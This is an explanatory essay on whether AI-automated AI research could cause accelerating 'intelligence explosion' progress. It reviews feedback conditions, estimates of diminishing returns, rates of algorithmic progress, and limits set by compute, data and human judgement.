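Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose r is 1.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.5 per cent. The product is 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so progress slows even though r is above 1. If AI then takes over more of the research, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.9 per cent instead of 0.5, the product becomes 1.08 and progress accelerates.

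In the simpler model, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r remains. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses an intermediate case, in which research depends on both AI labour and experimental compute, but only the labour grows. Doubling the labour therefore less than doubles research effort, so r has to be higher for research to keep accelerating.

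Cunningham and colleagues tested their condition with rough figures. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI fits across many benchmarks. The third term is about 6.5 on that scale, so each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to meet the condition. Engineers at Anthropic had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 ECI points. That is about 9 per cent a point, which gives a product of a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but they also expect the gain per point to grow as models improve.

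These calculations hold compute fixed. In practice, better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to include these loops by adding up the strength of each. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6 and the loops through revenue added 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and progress could accelerate even though neither kind would be enough alone. The economic loops are slower because a company must sell its products and build data centres before it benefits.

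### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a closely related condition by following what happens to one small improvement. It makes later research more productive, which leads to further improvements, but it also uses up an opportunity and leaves the remaining ones harder. The balance is a reproduction number, like the number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic:

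R_AI = χa/σ.

Here a is the gain in research productivity that a small gain in capability could bring, χ (chi) is the share of that productivity gain that survives testing, training and deployment in the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which the same gain in capability makes further progress harder. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, half of that reaches the next system, and the remaining work becomes 1 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 3/1 = 1.5, and each improvement leads to a larger one.

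The two conditions are the same if we measure capability by the logarithm of A. In the simple model, the realised gain χa is then λ, the hardening rate σ is β, and the reproduction number is r. With the more realistic responses, the reproduction number equals the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate.

Burtsev's version makes it easier to separate fast progress from compounding progress. A company that doubles its staff and chips will move faster, but it will also use up the easy improvements faster. In the basic model, both rates rise in proportion, so the reproduction number stays the same. When the number first rises above 1, the extra growth starts so slowly that it looks like an ordinary speed-up.

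The speed of growth also depends on development time, because an improvement has to get into a new model before it can help with research. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each new model takes six months to develop, an initial advantage can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year. Hiring more researchers cannot raise that limit unless they shorten the development cycle.

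Feedback can make a large difference even when the reproduction number stays below 1. In Burtsev's simulations, a system without feedback takes 96 years to get 80 per cent of the way to its limit. Weak feedback that keeps the number below 1 cuts this to 74 years. With somewhat stronger feedback, the number rises just above 1 for a time, and the system reaches the halfway point in 13 years instead of 24. By then the number has fallen below 1 again. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured the quantities directly.

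The condition can also hold for a whole industry when it holds for no single company. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory's improvements would compound in isolation, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both laboratories make one improvement, each then gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1, so improvements compound across the two. A company that measured only how its own improvements feed back into its own research could miss this effect, even if its measurements were accurate.

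### Good's inference, step by step

There is nothing to dispute in Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, though it leaves open whether anyone can build one.

Good then counts the design of machines as an intellectual activity. That is mostly right, but developing AI also involves testing designs on chips, which takes time. A machine with better ideas than any person may have to wait for the same experiments, so we can't tell how much faster it would make progress just from knowing that it is the best designer.

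If people built the best machine they could, and that machine is a better designer than they are, then it seems the machine could design a better one. The same argument applies to the next machine, provided that greater intelligence keeps bringing greater skill at design.

The explosion is not guaranteed. The gains might shrink towards a ceiling, and in the Jones model the explosion can fail to happen even without one. If r = 0.8 and AI does all the research, with each generation designing a successor twice as efficient, efficiency rises without limit, but each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last. If the first takes six months, the twentieth takes more than thirteen years.

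Good therefore needs a further premise, that the product of the three responses is above 1 and remains there for many rounds.

Even that premise establishes acceleration only in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues point out that capability might not accelerate with it. AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper while other important abilities improve slowly, for example because they depend on data that cheaper training does not supply. Good's conclusion is about intelligence in general, so it also depends on efficiency gains continuing to produce broader ability.

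### A large speed-up that fades

Full automation could multiply research labour very quickly. Forethought considers a case in which 30 equally capable AI systems replace each researcher and each system thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Its median guess is that software progress would become eight times faster. The speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold because the systems would duplicate some of one another's work and share a fixed amount of experimental compute.

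What happens after that jump depends on r. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every twelve months, and automation cuts this to six weeks. If r is 0.8 and λ is 1, the doubling time starts to lengthen immediately, but it takes twelve doublings to get back to twelve months. Over those twelve doublings, efficiency rises roughly 4,000-fold in about four and a half years, compared with twelve years at the old pace.

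A second company gets no initial jump from automation, but its r is 1.25. Its first doubling still takes twelve months, the next takes a little over ten, and the pace keeps rising. Twelve doublings take it more than six years. It overtakes the first company, whose progress is slowing, after about six and a half years.

Eth and Davidson give a more extreme example. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, there would be about 30 doublings in the first year, equal to five years of progress at the pace they estimated for 2025. The second year would bring about one and a half years of progress at that pace, and the third about one. The loop would have been weakening from the start, even though people living through the first year would reasonably call it explosive. All of the extra speed would have come from the initial increase in labour.

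A temporary speed-up of this size might matter as much for policy and safety as continued acceleration, although the pace later falls unless someone adds more chips, labour or a better method.

### Why acceleration may end

The responses in the condition are unlikely to stay constant. Fixed hardware can run only a finite number of programs, so its software must have a limit to how good it can become, and r has to fall as the software approaches that limit.

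Forethought represents this by lowering r by the same amount after every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, long before progress stops. If r starts at 1.2, Forethought's median estimate, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in doublings. Forethought guesses that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion, or 20 to 53 doublings, so acceleration would last for about three to nine doublings. If r started at 3, acceleration would last for two-thirds of the doublings. Nobody knows whether r would decline this evenly, and Forethought says the assumption could be too strict or too generous.

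Acceleration can also stop because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training uses half of its compute on one step and half on another, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting that step's compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Cutting it by another factor of 100 saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs. Some of these easier improvements are also limited. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

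Burtsev's simulations follow the same course. Even with the strongest feedback, the reproduction number rises, progress becomes very fast, and the number then falls below 1 as the remaining opportunities get harder. But the limit in these simulations applies to one way of building AI. A new architecture or training method could open up easier improvements and push the number above 1 again. A research programme might therefore go through several bursts of acceleration separated by slower periods, and the length of each burst would depend on how much was left to find.

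## Estimates of diminishing returns in AI research

Economists infer r from historical data by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. They have to infer it because nobody can rerun the history of AI with twice as many researchers.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, r is 6/4, or 1.5. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates.

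The naive method is exact when efficiency and effort have both grown at steady exponential rates for a long time. When the growth rate of effort changes, efficiency takes time to catch up, and the ratio is wrong in the meantime. Suppose r is really 1 (with λ and β both 1), and a company's efficiency and effort have both been doubling every year. If the company starts quadrupling its effort every year, efficiency rises only 2.5-fold in the first year, so the method gives an r of 0.66. If the company instead freezes its effort, efficiency still rises by 69 per cent in the next year, and the estimate of r is infinite because the growth in effort is zero.

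Cunningham and colleagues use the shortcut for AI because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth so far. They don't expect the shortcut to keep working if automation changes the pace of research, which is when an accurate estimate of r would matter most.

### Chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues had their best software data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points the program gains from each new version and from more computing power. With both estimates, Elo gains can be converted into efficiency gains, with about 99 points equal to a doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completed each day.

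Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones model to the full record, they got an r of 0.83. The naive estimate was almost three times too high, and it put r above 1 instead of below it. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year. In the fitted model, the rest of Stockfish's growth was temporary, because the project started with many easy improvements still to find.

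The estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't rule out an r slightly above 1. It also doesn't establish how much of the progress the testing caused. Contributors may run more tests when they have a promising idea, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers on each. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it for each kind using that single observation.

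| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Naive r | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (interpreting images) | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimising under linear constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

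SAT solvers have the highest r, though they improved much more slowly than computer vision. The number of authors in SAT solving doubled about every eight years, compared with every 13 months in computer vision, so even slow progress implies high returns. However, Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers from a paper which found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and they assumed that hardware performance doubled every two years.

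All four medians are above 1, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives more weight to chess because the chess data are much better. It also points out that "efficiency" means different things in these fields. In computer vision, it refers to the compute needed for training, and in reinforcement learning, to the amount of experience a system needs. The feedback argument requires that the same chips can run more AI researchers, which neither measure quite captures.

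Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used for the whole US economy. They estimated r at about 0.25, close to the earlier estimate of 0.3, but could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that, for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of research getting harder, 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent years. An estimate of r therefore assumes that the measured effort drives the measured progress, and the data often can't confirm this.

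### How fast algorithms improve

For language models, even the growth of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. Researchers usually compare models' training compute with their benchmark scores and attribute any improvement that compute does not explain to better software. But companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, put the gain at about 3-fold a year. It studied pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites similar figures, including a guess of 4-fold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3-fold from the falling price of using open models.

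By February 2026, Ho thought that about 10-fold a year was more likely once later stages of training were included, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives this estimate, also lists two results from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI): 6-fold from its main method and 20-fold from an alternative. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher range of 16-fold to 60-fold.

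The lowest figures come from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues summarise these figures as 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. The table below shows what each rate implies if research effort triples every year.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
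| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2.5 to 3.7 |

Epoch AI suggests that replacing a 3-fold gain with a 10-fold gain should raise estimates of r several-fold. With the shortcut, which measures gains in doublings, a 3-fold gain is about 1.6 doublings and a 10-fold gain is about 3.3, so r only slightly more than doubles.

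Still, the choice of rate alone can move r from well below 1 to well above it. Some of the estimates are also extremely noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

The highest rates are probably the least relevant to a research loop. MIRI's figure is for catching up, or matching a capability that some model has already reached. A developer doing this can train on a larger model's output. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher's capabilities and needed about 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A system trying to build the most capable model yet has no better model to copy.

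Earlier estimates implied that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated that those they had not tested added less than another 10-fold, for a total below 100-fold.

Much of the difference came from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM when training used 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending this trend to 10²³ operations, the study's figure for the frontier of training compute in 2024 and 2025, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

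Measured efficiency can rise without any new discovery, because some designs save more compute at larger scales. Suppose a design cuts the compute needed for this year's largest training run by a factor of 10, and for next year's, which is four times as large, by a factor of 20. The usual methods would record a doubling of efficiency, which would be counted as a result of research in estimates of r, although it came from buying more chips. If AI systems took over the research but training runs stopped growing, this part of the gain would stop too.

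*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for this effect and found it negligible. But it relied on published models, which differ from one another in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Their largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ operations, however, so they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. They have made a good case that the effect exists, but its size at the frontier is much less certain.

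Better data may account for much of the rest. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data and training environments. Ho thinks this better explains why capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Progress from better data might depend less on larger training runs, which would make a high r more plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

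### What counts as research effort

Research effort, the other half of the ratio, is no easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a combination of human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending. If a company divides its budget well, an extra dollar is equally useful whichever input it buys, so an input's share of the budget shows how much 1 per cent more of it would add to research effort.

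Suppose a third of the budget goes to researchers, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to chips, whose number grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows almost exactly 3-fold a year. These figures are close to published estimates, but none of those estimates measures quite the right quantity. The growth in researchers is based on employee counts, which include people who do no research. The growth in chips is for the whole world, and the one-third share comes from the cost of training particular models. There was almost no information on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

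The choice of measure changes r considerably. If efficiency triples every year and effort is measured only by staff numbers, r is 1.6 when those numbers double each year and 1.0 when they triple.

Some researchers count published papers or their authors instead, but this misses ideas that come from other fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, a way of passing information around a layer of the network that became popular through research on computer vision. A count of papers on language would leave that research out, and a count of staff at AI companies would leave out university researchers. But including every paper on computer vision would add a lot of work that never helped language models.

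Leaving out such contributions usually makes r too low, because a new field starts small and so grows quickly. Suppose 100 specialists work on a technology, and 900 people in neighbouring fields also contribute to it. In one year, the number of specialists doubles, the number of other contributors grows by 10 per cent, and efficiency doubles. Counting only the specialists gives an r of 1, while counting everyone equally gives an r of about 4, because total research effort grew by just 19 per cent. The correct value depends on how much the work in neighbouring fields contributed, which can't be determined by counting people or papers.

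Erdil and colleagues found that choosing the measure of effort that best fits the data often fails, because in many fields no measure predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate's data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize", according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. A few months later, Ho reviewed estimates of r for AI software, which lay on both sides of 1 and had very wide ranges.

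An r of 1 also describes what happens when researchers and compute grow together. If AI multiplies only research labour, and labour accounts for a third of research effort, then doubling labour raises effort by only about 26 per cent. In a simple model with fixed shares, the relevant figure is then a third of r, so even the r of 2.1 implied by Ho's best guess falls to 0.7.

### Turning estimates into forecasts

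Eth and Davidson read this evidence more optimistically, as a sign that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They consider 3-fold a year too low for algorithmic progress, which would make estimates of r that rely on it too low. They acknowledge that experiments and training runs take time, but note that better algorithms have made both more efficient. If this continues, each round of research could take less time than the one before.

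Forethought turned such judgements into probabilities by running a simulation many times with different assumptions. It drew r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Forethought chose, and running the simulation thousands of times doesn't make those ranges more accurate. If r is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, it has a 58 per cent chance of being above 1. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.2 would cut that chance to 44 per cent, and the evidence hardly favours one range over the other. In a discussion of the results, one author agreed that the simulation greatly understated the uncertainty about how far software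 can improve before it reaches its limits. Allowing for more uncertainty would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely.

A rough estimate can also seem more reliable once another model adopts it. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25 for software, citing Erdil and colleagues. That value is a rounded summary of estimates for individual fields, which range from 0.83 to 3.5. *GATE* allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in the parameter it derives from this value, but readers who look only at the default result won't see that.

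### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each ECI point increases research effort by about 15 per cent, and that each point has so far increased it by about 9 per cent. Both estimates depend on rough inputs.

The threshold calculation uses an r of 1 and a response of capability to efficiency of 6.5, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points and a tripling adds about 7. The 6.5 comes from comparing the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. Using it here assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, which may be wrong if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

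Better algorithms have been adding about 7 ECI points a year, and keeping up that pace has required research effort to triple every year. For AI to keep up the pace without more people or chips, each year's 7 points would have to triple research effort. The threshold is therefore an increase in research effort of about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI. For OpenAI to reach the threshold, that four-point increase would have to make its research about 75 per cent more productive.

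To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. They assume no gain at that point, because studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. They then spread the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's engineers later reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This gives 9 per cent a point, so 7 points would raise research effort about 1.9-fold, well short of the tripling required.

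Even 9 per cent is probably too high. The 4-fold figure is the engineers' own estimate, from a survey in the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and a 2-fold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. The calculation also treats a gain in engineers' productivity as an equal gain in research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a 4-fold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 3 per cent a point.

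Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the return on each point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was of almost no use to them. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10 per cent in total, and the last eight had provided the rest of the 4-fold gain, each of the last eight would have raised it by more than 16 per cent. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the loop would already have passed the threshold.

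The return might rise as companies spend more of their research budgets on running AI, because a better model improves only the part of research that AI does. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older estimates that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more compute for running the model. If so, running AI would have to take up at least half of the research budget to reach the threshold, or all of it at the lower estimate. No company has published this share, but it is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

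This growth also affects r. If research effort now grows 5-fold a year while efficiency still triples, the shortcut gives an r of about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 23 per cent a point. But efficiency may not yet reflect such a recent increase in effort. If so, the shortcut would understate r, as it did for the company that began to quadruple its effort.

The conclusion could also change if algorithms have been improving faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. With Ho's rate of 10-fold a year and the other inputs unchanged, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. Any rate above roughly 7-fold a year would bring the threshold below the reported figure.

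However, the other inputs might also change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats capability as a straight line plotted against the logarithm of training compute, and algorithmic progress as an upward shift of that line. If the line rises by 7 points in a year and has a slope of 6.5, matching the improvement with compute alone would take about three times as much compute. If the slope were 3.1, it would take about ten times as much. The estimate of algorithmic progress would then rise from 3-fold to 10-fold, which would raise r, but the response of capability to efficiency would fall by the same factor, so the threshold would stay at 15 per cent.

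A faster rate therefore changes the conclusion only if models also gain more points each year with training compute held fixed. If research effort triples each year and each point adds 9 per cent, better algorithms would have to contribute almost 13 points a year instead of 7.

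## Limits set by compute, data and human judgement

Existing estimates of r come from years when companies added staff and chips together. Automation would multiply labour without adding chips, so its effect depends on how far extra labour can substitute for compute.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of thinking and coding and five of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks. Even if they become instantaneous, the project still takes five weeks, so output only doubles. Labour and compute are complements here, because more of one helps little without more of the other. They would be substitutes if researchers could use their extra time to shorten the wait, perhaps by designing an experiment that answers the same question with a tenth of the chips.

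Economists often describe the whole range between these cases with one formula:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The formula raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average and then undoes the power. The power depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), where each input's share of research effort stays fixed. The table shows how much research effort rises when only labour grows and the two inputs have equal weight.

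| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ten-week project matches the row for 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies if AI can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, however much labour is added, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed team of people would produce accelerating progress even without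 AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The ceiling may be high, though. With equal weights and σ at 0.9, it is 512 times the starting effort, so an elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a very large speed-up.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. The more easily a company can replace labour with compute, the more its compute per employee should have grown in response. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. At that value, when compute halves in price relative to wages, companies use about six times as much of it per employee.

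This calculation treats an hour of chip time as equally useful whatever the size of the company's models, but larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If chips halve in price while the largest training run becomes four times as big, each of these experiments costs twice as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

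| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the 0.89 is below 1, unlike the main estimate. Even the more optimistic version therefore depends on how one prices chips.

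The weakest data are on experimental compute, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect their estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be off, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap is so wide that 27 data points are too few to settle the question.

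The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. In the second version this doesn't help, because the same algorithms also go into the next full-sized model, and an experiment that must scale with that model still takes the same fraction of the chips. Better prediction could help, because if researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. AI systems that kept getting better at such extrapolation would keep increasing the number of useful experiments the same chips could run.

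### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Small experiments predict an idea's value poorly when that value changes with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over LSTMs by 2023. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain, counted in doublings, and both save more compute in larger runs.

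The change in dividing compute is a good example of how small tests mislead. A rule published in 2020 favoured larger models over more data. A 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla, increased both equally. At the sizes on which researchers had based the first rule, the two are about equally efficient, and the gap opens only in bigger runs. An AI system confined to small experiments would have seen little reason to switch. (Gundlach and colleagues don't know which rule many developers actually followed, so the 3.7-fold gain is an estimate of what the change was worth to anyone who made it.)

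Scale may matter even more than these figures imply, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network on each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Two other papers put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with compute. An idea can also lose value with scale. One paper found that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute. There is no comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, but larger models have an advantage there because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reward.

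Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips, so automated researchers could make major discoveries that it has no way to use.

But the same paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected larger runs. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they would ever have, and no way to test them. A laboratory whose supply of chips stopped growing would have a strong reason to look for methods that get more from small runs, and it might find them.

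This reply weakens the inference from the past, but it doesn't show that good small-scale methods exist. University researchers have worked with small budgets all along, so some were already looking for such methods. Yet the small-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for came to less than 100-fold in eleven years. This is only modest evidence that there is little to find, because an automated laboratory could search much harder than universities did.

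Forethought adds that scale-dependence could make an intelligence explosion more likely if it starts late, because each increase in compute may open up a new set of useful algorithms. Researchers with training runs of 10³² operations might then find many improvements that were out of reach at 10²⁷, and it would be hard to predict how many from past rates of discovery.

### Better data and better choices

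Data could also hold progress back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a comparison he commissioned of public training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. This work requires no expertise outside machine learning, so Patel expects AI systems that can do machine-learning research to be able to do it too.

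Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for the later stages of training, where AI systems could help design the environments models practise in. Someone still has to decide what counts as success in those environments. One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that turning fuzzy goals into scores that a model can't game is most of the work of building general AI.

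Patel replied that AI research already has good scores. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity. An automated laboratory could use such tests to check whether a new learning method works. But the tests don't provide the experience a model would need to learn to run a hospital ward, so Patel's reply depends on finding methods that need much less of that experience.

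People still supply most of the judgement about which experiments to run, and that judgement is scarce. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and one idea in twenty works, so it finds five improvements. If AI raises the number of ideas from 200 to 20,000 but can't tell which are promising, the laboratory still runs 100 experiments and finds five improvements. If AI chooses well enough that one tested idea in five works, the laboratory finds twenty improvements with the same chips.

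Good judgement is one of the main ways labour can substitute for compute. If only people have it, their time becomes the bottleneck, however many AI systems are writing code. Scale can partly replace judgement. Forethought gives the example that, at today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that nobody would need much judgement to notice.

### Acceleration in some abilities only

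Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms, which are all the research loop needs, from the broad ones that matter for the wider economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Progress would probably also speed up in other work that computers can check, such as mathematics and much of software engineering, but stay slow in messier fields.

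Their best guess is that gains in efficiency will keep raising capability at the same rate as before, because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But the ECI is built from benchmarks, so it might not show a slowdown in abilities that nobody knows how to score.

Patel argues that narrow progress would spread. The transformer's inventors wanted to beat existing translation systems, but their design also worked for predicting text and generating images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and now people use them in many fields. Patel also points out that GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. If automated research made that much progress in one year, the gains would be broad even if the research itself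 was narrow.

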